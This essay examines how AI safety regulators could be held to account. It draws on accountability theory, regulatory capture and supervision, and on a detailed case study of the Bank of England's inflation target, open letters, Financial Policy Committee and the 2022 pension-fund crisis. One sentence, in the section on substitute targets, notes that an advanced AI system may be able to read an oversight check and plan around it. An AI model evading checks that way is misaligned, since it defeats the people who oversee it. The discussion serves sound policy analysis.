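# Holding AI safety regulators to account: targets, duties to explain, and independence

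## What it means to hold a safety regulator to account

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power over an activity that can hurt people. Safety regulators license reactors, approve medicines, certify aircraft and examine banks, and most can stop what they judge too dangerous. Governments have begun to set up or debate similar bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available. An AI safety regulator would hold wide powers over a technology whose risks few outsiders can judge, so someone outside the regulator must be able to tell whether it is doing its job. Governments have held older regulators to account mainly through stated targets, duties to explain missed targets in public, appointees whom neither ministers nor companies can easily direct, and outside bodies that check the regulator's work.

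People often use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an official who behaves openly and fairly. The mechanism is more useful for designing a regulator because an observer can check whether it exists.

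The definition excludes many practices that are often called accountability. A regulator that puts its inspection reports online is transparent, but it has not given an account to anyone unless a particular forum examines the reports and can respond. Consulting the public before a decision doesn't count either, because an account concerns past conduct. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions", though, because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but still secure redress.

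Suppose an AI regulator approves a model, and criminals later use it to shut down a hospital network. The regulator then has to answer to several groups. A parliamentary committee will want to know whether it served its purpose, a court whether it acted within the law, and the state auditor whether it spent its money well. Other scientists may question its tests, and patients' groups may question its priorities. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each group applies its own criteria and may reach a different verdict on the same conduct.

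A forum may ask a regulator about its procedure (did the staff run the tests they had promised?) or about the result (did people come to harm?). Process targets concern what a regulator does, such as the share of models it examines before release, and outcome targets concern the state of the world, such as the number of deaths. Forums also differ in the consequences they can impose. Legislators can cut a budget or rewrite a statute, and a court can quash a decision. An auditor usually has no such power and relies on parliament to act on the findings, an arrangement Bovens calls diagonal accountability. The party that should answer within the regulator may be the organisation itself, its head, every member of its board, or the individual who signed the approval.

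Too much accountability can do harm. Bovens warns that overly rigorous democratic control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies", and that heavy checking for misconduct can make it harder for them to learn from mistakes.

### What the legislature cannot see

Delegation makes a regulator hard to hold to account. Voters give power to representatives, who give most of it to ministers, who give some of it to agencies, and at each step the person given the task tends to know more about it than the person who delegated it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, points out that companies, in turn, generally know more than their regulators. AI companies are themselves still finding out what their systems can do. A legislator trying to judge an AI regulator would therefore be judging the regulator's reading of evidence that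 even the companies producing it only partly understand.

Bank supervisors traditionally said they could not publish what they knew about the state of a bank, so legislators could not judge the supervision until a bank failed. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, described this arrangement in *Unelected Power* (2018), a lecture on his book of the same name, and called it a "trust us" regime.

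Even with full access to the files, a forum can learn little from a regulator's clean record when the harm in question is rare. Suppose a careful regulator holds the chance of a catastrophe to 0.1 per cent a year, while a careless one lets it reach 1 per cent. The careful regulator has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe and the careless one has a 90 per cent chance, so ten safe years barely distinguish them. The record would have to stay clean for about 330 years to be twenty times likelier under the careful regulator than under the careless one. Forums that judge only by disasters will therefore learn of bad regulation very late, and will sometimes blame a good regulator for bad luck.

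### How much discretion supervisors hold

Detailed rules could reduce the problem by leaving the regulator little to decide, but Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that they would not work well for AI because they would soon be out of date. He favours supervision, an approach from banking that combines strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. They can offer informal advice, demand changes, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills proposes that the law require AI companies to submit to supervision before they do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

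The staff who exercise this discretion can be few and very close to the firm. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These teams choose what to investigate and how hard to press. They also work largely in secret, because promising confidentiality is one of their main ways to get firms to cooperate.

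Wills lists several drawbacks of supervision, including arbitrary decisions, undue deference to the industry, and supervisors so vigorous that they impede useful inventions. In the abstract of his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he acknowledges that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited accountability. He thinks frontier AI meets the three conditions he sets for accepting supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, supervision could achieve it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

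*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure how safe a model is, and treats this as a further reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That seems right for the companies, but without such a measure the legislature also has no standard for judging the supervisors. The case for giving supervisors discretion is therefore strongest where outsiders are least able to judge how they use it.

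### Independence from whom, and over what

Legislators often make regulators independent so that politicians cannot interfere in their day-to-day decisions. A regulator with goal independence chooses its own objective, while one with operational independence chooses only how to reach an objective set by someone else. In central banking, as Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains, the second kind is usually called instrument independence, where the law fixes the goal and the bank sets interest rates. Under the same arrangement for AI, the legislature would decide how much risk the public should bear, and the regulator would decide which models to test and when to refuse one.

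Vague statutes blur the difference. In one of Tucker's examples, US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". If the legislature hasn't decided what is adequate, the regulator has to, and so it chooses part of its own goal.

Tucker calls an agency independent of politicians only if it controls its instruments, its policymakers have job security and its budget does not depend on an annual vote. Job security often means for-cause removal, a rule that officials can lose their posts only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In 2018 Tucker counted the Federal Reserve as independent by this test, but not the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, because Congress voted on the commission's budget every year.

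None of this protects a regulator from the industry. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler set out to explain how relatively small groups obtain regulation that suits them. Because the state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, its power is a potential resource for any industry that can direct it. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018), though he allowed that it may also be forced on an industry. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it has become the standard reference for the idea that a regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates.

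"As a rule" is a strong claim, and later economists have softened it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's view that safety rules may do good on balance and still shelter large firms from competition. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small innovator. The same could happen in AI if only the largest developers could afford a licence.

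Regulators can be captured without being bribed. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes material capture, such as the hope of a well-paid job at the firm, from cultural capture, in which officials absorb the outlook of people they meet every day. Wills's remedies, which the essay quotes, include moving supervisors between firms at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and having other organisations review their work. Some measures that make a regulator more independent of government can make it less independent of industry. Financial regulators, for example, are commonly funded by fees from the firms they oversee, which frees them from an annual budget vote but makes their income depend on the industry, though a compulsory levy gives a firm much less leverage than a voluntary payment would. Officials whom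 no minister can dismiss may also still want a job at a firm they supervise.

### Tucker's conditions for handing over power

Credible commitment is a better reason than expertise for a democracy to give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. Politicians may sincerely want low inflation or sound banks and still sacrifice them for a boom before an election, so the public has reason to doubt their promises. Insulated officials are not competing for votes and can hold to the policy. Expertise is not a sufficient reason, Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician.

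But why would they? Tucker's answer is reputation. They will stick to the task if they care about the esteem of the public and their peers, and if that esteem depends on their delivering what the legislature asked for. Money and Banking reprints the seven conditions that follow in his book. In paraphrase, legislators should delegate to an insulated agency only if:

1. they can specify the goal;
2. public preferences about it are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
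3. elected politicians would struggle to commit credibly to a settled policy;
4. the agency's instruments can be expected to work, and a community of experts outside the agency exists;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values or about the balance of political power;
6. legislative committees are able to oversee both the agency's conduct and the design of the regime;
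7. society can confer enough esteem to bind officials to the goal.

Frontier AI fits the third condition well, because a minister gains from investment now, while an accident may happen in a successor's term. Whether it meets the fourth is more doubtful while experts lack an agreed measure of a model's safety. It seems to meet the fifth only if the legislature itself decides how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

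Above all, Tucker wants a regulator to have an objective whose achievement outsiders can monitor. He argues in an essay for the Cato Institute that a vague objective does not constrain an official, and that a commitment to something indeterminate is "hardly commitment at all". People cannot admire or shame a regulator for its performance if they cannot tell what it was supposed to achieve. He also distinguishes the agency's accountability to the legislature for how it uses its powers from legislators' accountability to voters for designing the regime and keeping it going. If the objective is vague, the agency and legislators can blame each other when something goes wrong.

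If nobody can monitor AI risk in this way, Tucker's scheme, read strictly, would put the regulator's task under political control. A minister would decide which models companies may release, and experts would advise in public. That would bring back the short-term thinking that made it attractive to insulate regulators from politics. Tucker's treatment of finance suggests an alternative. He found no monitorable objective for managing the credit cycle, so he proposed a standard of resilience instead. Under that standard, the financial system should keep its core services running under stress, and politicians would approve how much resilience to require. An AI regulator might similarly answer for whether safeguards withstand a specified attack, even if it could not measure the total risk.

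A substitute measure is useful only if it tracks the danger, and companies or regulators may game it by improving the figure without improving safety. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that existing forms of oversight developed around slower activities inside one country, with risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo, whereas an advanced AI system may be able to read the check and plan around it. A target borrowed from banking or aviation therefore needs new evidence that it tracks the harm from AI, though a useful target may still exist.

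### Two opposite errors

Even a well-measured target can mislead if it counts only one kind of mistake. A regulator can approve a dangerous system or block a safe one. Wills names both risks, failing to reduce harm and stifling innovation, but the public can see the first more easily. A harmful approval may leave identifiable victims and a signed record of the decision, while the people who would have benefited from a wrongly blocked system usually never find out.

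Nuclear power is a standard example. *Radical Optionality* argues that excessive regulation kept nuclear energy expensive and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. The figure depends on how much power from dirtier sources the extra reactors would have replaced, and part of the point is that nobody can identify the individuals who died.

A regulator that is blamed more for the harm it allows than for the benefit it blocks can become too strict. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit if it is safe. Approval is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *pH*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the regulator should approve any system with less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. But suppose critics hold it responsible for all the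 harm it allows and only a tenth of the benefit it blocks. To protect itself, it will approve only systems with less than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a threshold ten times stricter than the public interest requires.

With frontier AI, a regulator could easily err towards leniency rather than caution. A company whose product is stuck in review knows exactly what the delay costs and can complain immediately, while a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe has no obvious victim until the catastrophe happens. Bank supervisors before 2008 faced a situation closer to this. Which error a regulator drifts towards depends on who can see the harm and who can complain about it, so a forum needs evidence of both kinds of error to judge the regulator fairly.

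As of late 2026, the European Union has the most formal oversight of frontier AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that supervision and enforcement under the EU's AI Act fall almost entirely on the European Commission's AI Office and market surveillance authorities. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but has no statutory power over the companies that make them. The United States has no statutory regulator of frontier AI. Lawfare describes an ad hoc approach there, in which the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model. That restriction has since been lifted through informal negotiations.

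## The Bank of England, with a target for inflation and none for financial stability

The Bank of England has two main policy committees. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2 per cent, and anyone can check the result each month. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) tries to stop banks and markets from failing in ways that would damage the whole economy, but it has no numerical target. The Governor chairs both committees, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) writes to both every year, and the same committee of MPs questions their members. Because the two committees have so much in common, comparing them shows fairly directly what outsiders gain when a public body has a numerical target, though their tasks also differ in other ways.

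### Who sets the target and who must meet it

The government handed control of interest rates to the Bank in 1997, and Parliament wrote the arrangement into the Bank of England Act 1998. The Act requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. It doesn't define price stability. The Treasury must do so at least once in every 12-month period beginning on 1 June, according to HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*, and the Chancellor sets out the definition in a public letter called the remit. In the latest remit, dated 28 October 2026, John Healey confirmed a target of 2 per cent for the 12-month rise in the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), as ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England’s 2% inflation target* (2026) reports. The target applies at all times and is symmetric, so inflation of 1 per cent is as much a miss as inflation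 of 3 per cent.

The Bank therefore has operational independence but not goal independence, and a Chancellor could change the inflation target every year. The Bank told MPs in December 2026 that annual remits are unusual and that other countries review theirs perhaps every five years, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). The Act also lets the Treasury direct the Bank on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval, though no government has used that power.

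Nine people vote on interest rates. The Crown appoints the Governor and three deputy governors on ministers' advice, and the Chancellor appoints four external members, mostly economists, for three-year terms. The Governor chooses the ninth member, in practice the Bank's chief economist, after consulting the Chancellor. Ministers therefore effectively choose eight of the nine members. MPs on the Treasury Committee question new appointees but cannot veto them. According to ABC Money, the Bank told MPs that ministers dominate such appointments in other countries too, but that British ministers have somewhat more discretion than is usual in major advanced economies. GRIP, a compliance news service, suggested in a commentary on the House of Lords' 2023 inquiry that the Treasury could be more open about how it makes these appointments.

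Once in post, members are hard to remove. The Bank can dismiss one, with the Chancellor's consent, for long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness for the job, but not for missing the inflation target. Each member must still answer individually for their votes. The Bank publishes who voted for what (in September 2026 the committee split 6–3 in favour of leaving rates at 3.75 per cent), and members send written reports to MPs. In *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, for example, Pill (2026) set out his voting record as chief economist alongside his account of the economy.

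### The open letter

If inflation moves more than one percentage point from the target in either direction, the Governor must write to the Chancellor in public. The trigger is therefore a figure above 3 per cent or below 1 per cent. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the government's collection of the exchanges, lists what the Governor has to cover:

- the outlook for inflation, and why it has moved away from the target;
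- what the committee is doing about it;
- the horizon over which the committee thinks it right to return to the target;
- the trade-off it has made between stabilising inflation and stabilising output;
- how all this meets the government's objectives for monetary policy.

The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the next MPC meeting, so that the committee has time to agree a strategy before the Governor has to defend it. If inflation is still outside the range after three months, the Governor must write another letter.

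This duty comes from the remit, and the 1998 Act does not mention it. Chancellors have put it in every remit since 1997, but a Chancellor, who is entitled to the explanation, could drop or weaken the duty in the next letter without asking Parliament.

CPI inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022, more than nine points above the target. The peak triggered no special procedure, because inflation had been above 3 per cent for over a year and the Governor, Andrew Bailey, was already writing a letter every three months. In his next letter, on 15 December, he blamed mainly the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, along with dearer imported goods and a shortage of workers at home. The committee had responded by raising Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, from 3 to 3.5 per cent, the ninth increase in a row. It expected inflation to start falling steeply around the middle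 of 2023. It faced a painful trade-off, because it also expected a long recession, which raising rates faster would have deepened.

Later letters gave more figures. In September 2025, when inflation was 3.8 per cent, the Bank of England (2025) attributed about 1 point of the 1.8-point overshoot to services and about 0.4 to food. It listed an increase in employers' National Insurance contributions among the causes of continuing pressure on labour costs. Rachel Reeves, who received the letter, had raised that tax herself. So some of the blame in a public explanation can fall on the minister who receives it.

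The letters also put the Bank's forecasts on record, so anyone can compare them with later ones and ask what changed. On 30 April 2026 the Bank of England (2026) explained a March inflation rate of 3.3 per cent. The Chancellor's reply that day, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), repeated the Bank's projection that inflation would dip to 3.1 per cent in the second quarter and return to 3.3 per cent in the third as the Iran war raised energy costs. LBC's *Inflation peak will be lower if energy prices stay at recent levels* reported that by November the Bank had raised interest rates to 4 per cent and was forecasting an inflation peak of around 5 per cent in the middle of 2027. Bailey told MPs that this forecast might be too pessimistic if energy prices stayed down.

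Governors have now written about 40 letters, but the first came ten years after independence. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean had estimated that inflation would be more than a point from the target perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of the time. The long wait was partly luck, because the world economy was unusually calm in those years. ABC Money reports that the Bank itself now says the framework was designed for much harder conditions than it met at first. More recently, inflation exceeded 2 per cent in all but three months of the five years to September 2026, according to The Standard's *BoE's Bailey says high energy prices make it harder*. The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) shows that the latest letter dates from that September, so another is due in December if inflation is still above 3 per cent.

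Nobody has lost a job over any of these letters. The Governor writes his own explanation, no independent body has to check it before publication, and the usual consequence is a polite reply. The letter on its own is weak accountability by Bovens's definition. It is still useful because the Governor cannot choose when to explain himself, and cannot leave out the horizon or the trade-off, which readers need to judge him later.

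### New Zealand's dismissal clause

New Zealand allowed a harsher consequence for failure. Under the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989, the finance minister and the Governor signed a public Policy Targets Agreement. The first agreement required inflation of between 0 and 2 per cent. The Governor alone, not a committee, was responsible for meeting the target. If his performance in meeting the agreed targets was inadequate, the minister could advise the Governor-General to dismiss him.

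In 1995, and again in 1996, the underlying measure of inflation used for the agreement went slightly above 2 per cent. The Reserve Bank's non-executive directors, who assessed the Governor, Don Brash, looked at the reasons and did not recommend dismissing him. He stayed, and at the end of 1996 a new coalition government agreed with him on a wider range of 0 to 3 per cent.

This outcome was probably sensible, since sacking a governor over a few tenths of a point would have been absurd. But it shows that the clause differed little in practice from a duty to explain. The word "inadequate" left room for judgement, so the directors had to ask why the miss had happened, and the minister had no penalty milder than dismissal. The clause may still have made Brash focus more on the target, but that is difficult to test with one governor in one country.

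New Zealand's parliament later spread responsibility for interest rates across a committee, which from 2019 set them under a remit from the minister. The committee also had an employment objective until a new government removed it in 2023. A new Act, in force from 2022, replaced the old dismissal clause with a general requirement of just cause. Inflation reached 7.3 per cent in 2022, missing the target by far more than in 1995 and 1996, and that November the minister reappointed the Governor, Adrian Orr, for another five years. Orr resigned in 2025 after a dispute over the Reserve Bank's funding.

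### Whether independence lowers inflation

A target and a letter would matter little if officials insulated from politics did no better than politicians. Tucker's point about credible commitment rests on the economic idea of time consistency. Once people have signed wage deals and loans expecting low inflation, a government is tempted to let prices rise a little faster, because this temporarily reduces unemployment and erodes debts. People expect this and build it into their wages and prices, so inflation ends up higher with no lasting gain in jobs.

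Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers tested this in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries from 1 to 4, averaging two existing indices built from features such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank must lend to the government. They then compared the scores with economic performance between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of 3.0 and 3.2 per cent. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6 per cent, and Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5. The countries in between mostly followed the same pattern, with lower inflation where the central bank was more independent. Independence had no visible relation to economic growth or unemployment, which suggested that countries could have lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

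A correlation among 16 countries could have many other explanations. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a powerful financial sector that dislikes inflation produces both an independent central bank and low inflation, and he found that the independence scores explained little once he allowed for this. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron reached a similar result in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), using controls such as openness to trade and past inflation. In Germany, the most obvious example, voters who remembered hyperinflation might have punished any government that let prices rise quickly, regardless of the Bundesbank's legal status. Scores based on law can also be misleading, because a governor whom ministers replace every two years isn't independent in practice, even if the statute grants independence.

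Britain's own record does not clearly show that independence lowered inflation either. CPI inflation has averaged 2.5 per cent since independence, against 7.3 per cent between 1967 and 1997, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), but the earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s. A speaker in the House of Lords, in Parallel Parliament's transcript *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), also pointed out that the government had published an inflation target since 1992, and that inflation was already at its target of 2.5 per cent, on the index then in use, when the Bank gained control of interest rates. On that account, the target had brought inflation down before the Bank became independent. One piece of evidence suggests that independence did help. The inflation that investors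 expected, as implied by government bond prices, fell within days of the announcement in May 1997, before the Bank could have changed inflation itself.

Independence probably helps, but by less than the 1993 scatter plot of countries suggests. For other regulators, it may be more important that economists have the data to argue about this. Most countries publish an inflation rate every month or quarter, so researchers can compare institutions, look for confounding causes and change their minds. Researchers have no comparable series for the safety of a financial system.

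### What the target did not reveal

By 2023 the MPC had clearly missed its inflation target. People could not tell from the inflation rate alone whether the committee had made bad decisions or had bad luck, and two outside reviews examined that question.

In a November 2023 report, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee supported the Bank's independence but concluded that the Bank, like other central banks, had made monetary policy errors as inflation rose. The committee worried that too little diversity of view among staff and policymakers had contributed. MoneyAge's *‘Reforms are vital’ to BoE performance, Economic Affairs Committee says* reported that the committee's chair, Lord Bridges, called for changes to governance, hiring and appointments. The committee also found that ministers had kept adding to the Bank's duties. City A.M.'s *Bank of England needs ‘pruning’ to deliver*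 counted 31 matters that the Bank had to consider or "have regard to", including climate change and international competitiveness. The committee wanted the Treasury to cut that list and Parliament to review the Bank's remit and operations every five years.

They got little of this. Bridges told the Lords in May 2024 that the response had been "somewhat defensive", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, and that the Bank had rejected a proposal to analyse how far money supply measures bear on its inflation outlook. A select committee can embarrass the Bank but has no power to make the Bank or the Treasury act.

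The Bank's own governing body commissioned the other review, on forecasting, from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had worsened in the pandemic and the energy shock by about as much as those of comparable central banks, which suggested bad luck. He was much more critical of the Bank's forecasting tools. Staff were working with out-of-date software and using judgement to make up for serious shortcomings in the main economic model. He also thought the Bank's fan charts, which show a spread of possible paths for inflation, told the public little, and he recommended publishing alternative scenarios instead. The Bank has taken this up, and Bailey (2026), in *Remaining anchored*, described building such scenarios into the committee's decisions.

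A reader of the open letters would not have learned about the software. Governors used the letters to explain shocks to the economy, as the remit requires, and had no obligation to discuss the Bank's own tools. An outsider with access to the Bank's staff found the fault.

In 2023 public satisfaction with how the Bank of England sets interest rates fell to a net score of minus 13 per cent, the lowest since the Bank's survey began in 1999, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The Bank forecasts average inflation above its 2 per cent target in every year from 2021 to 2027. UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review* reports that the Bank is considering publishing a strategy for how it responds to shocks. MPs have opened a new inquiry into whether independence still works after 30 years. Despite its gaps, the inflation target made the Bank's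 failure obvious enough for people to demand these explanations.

### A committee without a number

Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) in the Financial Services Act 2012. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors had mostly examined banks one at a time and missed dangers building up across the system. The FPC has 13 members: the Governor, four deputy governors, another Bank official, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which oversees the conduct of financial firms), five outsiders whom the Chancellor appoints, and a non-voting Treasury official. Its main objective is to help protect and enhance the stability of the British financial system. Subject to that, it supports the government's economic policy, including growth and employment.

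Neither the statute nor the Chancellor's annual letter to the FPC specifies how stable the financial system must be. On 28 October 2026, Healey wrote to both the MPC and the FPC. He gave the MPC a numerical inflation target and said the government "respects and fully supports" its operational independence. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), he gave the FPC a list of things to do with its instruments. He wanted its reforms to bank capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses, delivered "as quickly as possible". He also expected further proposals on overlapping requirements, and asked the committee to consider how its limits on mortgage lending could better support home ownership without prejudicing financial stability.

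The letter still puts stability first. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) stresses that the order of the objectives hasn't changed and that the passage on mortgages sets no new limit. Still, a minister who cannot specify how much stability to aim for ends up commenting on the tools. The Chancellor also asks, reasonably, for robust quantitative analysis of proposed measures wherever practicable, but an analyst can estimate the cost of extra capital to banks much more easily than the benefit of preventing a crisis.

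The FPC publishes a record of its policy meetings and, twice a year, a Financial Stability Report that sets out the risks it sees and what it has done about them. MPs question its members on both. The FPC decides for itself which risks are worth reporting, and no numerical trigger comparable to an inflation rate of 3.1 per cent obliges it to explain itself.

Stress tests come closest to a measurable standard. The Bank sets out a hypothetical severe recession, the large banks calculate their losses in it, and the Bank checks whether each would keep enough capital to go on lending. The first test, in 2014, assumed a 35 per cent fall in house prices. The Co-operative Bank failed it and had to produce a new capital plan. The tests are a version of the resilience standard that Tucker favours for finance. They work for judging the banks but are less useful for judging the FPC, because the committee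 helps to decide how severe the recession should be and how much capital is enough. In December 2025 it lowered its benchmark for capital across the banking system from about 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and nobody will know for years whether that was wise.

### Act or explain

The FPC can give the banking and conduct regulators binding directions, but only over a short list of instruments that Parliament has approved. Elsewhere it relies on recommendations, which it may make to anyone. It can make a recommendation act-or-explain ("comply or explain" in British law) when it addresses the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The regulator must then follow the recommendation as soon as reasonably practicable or tell the committee why it has not.

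In 2014, for example, the FPC recommended that the two regulators stop lenders from making more than 15 per cent of their new mortgages at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income, and they did. In 2025 the committee loosened how the limit applies to individual lenders, the change that Healey praised in his letter. The same device also applies to the FPC. When the Chancellor sends it recommendations with the remit, the committee must reply in writing, saying what it will do or why it will not act. A minister can therefore press the committee hard but cannot command it, and both sides must put their positions in writing.

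Such a rule is strongest when the two sides are separate. The Governor chairs both the FPC and the committee that runs the PRA, so if the PRA refused the FPC's advice, one part of the Bank would be explaining itself to another. This may be why open refusals are rare. When the PRA agrees, the advice may have been good, or the people involved may have settled the matter before publication.

The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to watch for dangers across its financial system. The Board can send warnings and recommendations to the EU, member states and national or European supervisors, but it cannot give orders. A recipient must report what it has done or give adequate reasons for doing nothing. If the Board finds the reasons inadequate, it tells the recipient and the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers sit, and it may publish its conclusion. It also grades how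 far recipients have complied. Someone other than the author must therefore decide whether the explanation is good enough, a step that Britain's inflation letter lacks.

### Bailey on why the second kind of independence is weaker

The Governor has argued that the lack of a numerical target makes the FPC's independence more fragile. In *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University in April 2026, Bailey (2026) says the case for delegation is much the same for both committees, since a government may sacrifice price stability or financial stability for short-term growth. But he thinks delegation over financial stability is "a less robust contract", because legislators cannot define the task as completely as they can for inflation, or measure whether the central bank has carried it out.

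Financial stability is hard to set a target for, partly because it is the absence of something. As Bailey puts it, "Success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens." It is also hard to define where acceptable risk ends and potential instability begins.

His other reason is that the FPC and the bank supervisors use many tools, each with an identifiable loser who will lobby against it, whereas an interest rate is a single tool that affects almost everybody. Any one of these rules may look dispensable on its own, though the set is essential. Supervising individual firms brings the strongest pressure, because it means making them do things they would not have chosen to do. Financial rules also overlap with legislation and with other departments' policies, so officials have to negotiate constantly with the government they are supposed to be independent of.

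Lobbying grows as memories of the last crisis fade, which is when defences should be strengthened. Bailey once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky on people's habit of deciding, some years after a crisis, that a new era has arrived. Afterwards, someone politely suggested to him that it might be time to stop quoting Minsky. Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank argues in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* that deregulation can leave the financial system so weak that a central bank has to put financial stability ahead of price stability, and so also loses its freedom to control inflation.

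Bailey's remedy is to give both committees one underlying objective, the value of money. Price stability protects its real value, which is what a pound will buy. Financial stability would protect its nominal value, so that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in any other. He leaves open whether this objective covers all of financial stability, since much lending now takes place outside banks, in funds whose investors should not expect a guaranteed value. He concludes that independence over financial stability is currently "not robust enough", and that central bankers have an even greater duty to explain themselves on this than on interest rates.

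Bailey has an obvious interest in the matter, because he heads an institution that is arguing for firmer protection. In a second speech that September, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (Bailey, 2026), he acknowledged that critics accuse central banks both of being too close to finance and of regulating it too harshly, and that attacks from opposite directions do not prove a central bank right. He based the Bank's legitimacy on the powers Parliament has delegated to it and on its duty to answer to the Treasury Committee.

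The account of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solution. A bank deposit is worth its face value every day until the bank fails, so the nominal value of money gives outsiders almost no warning. They can use it to identify a disaster, but not to tell whether a committee is holding the risk down or has been lucky, which is the problem a target was supposed to solve.

### The pension-fund crisis of 2022

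In September 2022, danger from pension funds tested the FPC's arrangements. Many British employers had promised their workers pensions of a fixed amount. The present cost of such promises rises when long-term interest rates fall. To protect themselves, the funds used liability-driven investment (LDI), using borrowed money and derivatives to hold more government bonds (gilts) than they could otherwise afford.

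Suppose a fund has £100 of its own and borrows £200 to buy £300 of long-dated gilts. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose roughly a fifth of their value. The fund now has £240 of gilts and still owes £200, which leaves £40 of its own money. Its debt has gone from twice its own money to five times. To get back to the original ratio, it has to sell £120 of gilts, half of what is left. When many funds do this at once, gilt prices fall again and the funds have to sell more.

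This began to happen after 23 September, when the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point within days. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts, on the FPC's recommendation. It bought about £19 billion before stopping on 14 October, and the market steadied. The purchases were awkward for the MPC, which was raising interest rates to slow the economy and had been about to start selling gilts.

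The FPC had seen part of the danger in 2018, when it looked at pension funds' borrowing and called for closer monitoring. But it had no published standard for how large a rise in yields the funds should be able to survive, so the warning didn't commit anyone to anything, and an outsider reading the Financial Stability Report could not tell that the problem was still there four years later. The act-or-explain power didn't help much either, because it covered the FCA and the PRA but not the Pensions Regulator, which oversees the schemes themselves.

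Explanations came quickly once the damage was public. Jon Cunliffe, the deputy governor for financial stability, sent the Treasury Committee a detailed account on 5 October, and parliamentary committees held inquiries. But MPs had to ask for that account, and the Bank had already intervened by then. People still disagree about how far to blame the tax cuts and how far to blame the regulators who had allowed such fragile funds. When inflation misses its target, people may dispute the cause, but they can agree on the size of the miss.

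Bailey's proposed objective would have done little to settle it, because every pound in a British bank account kept its face value throughout the episode.

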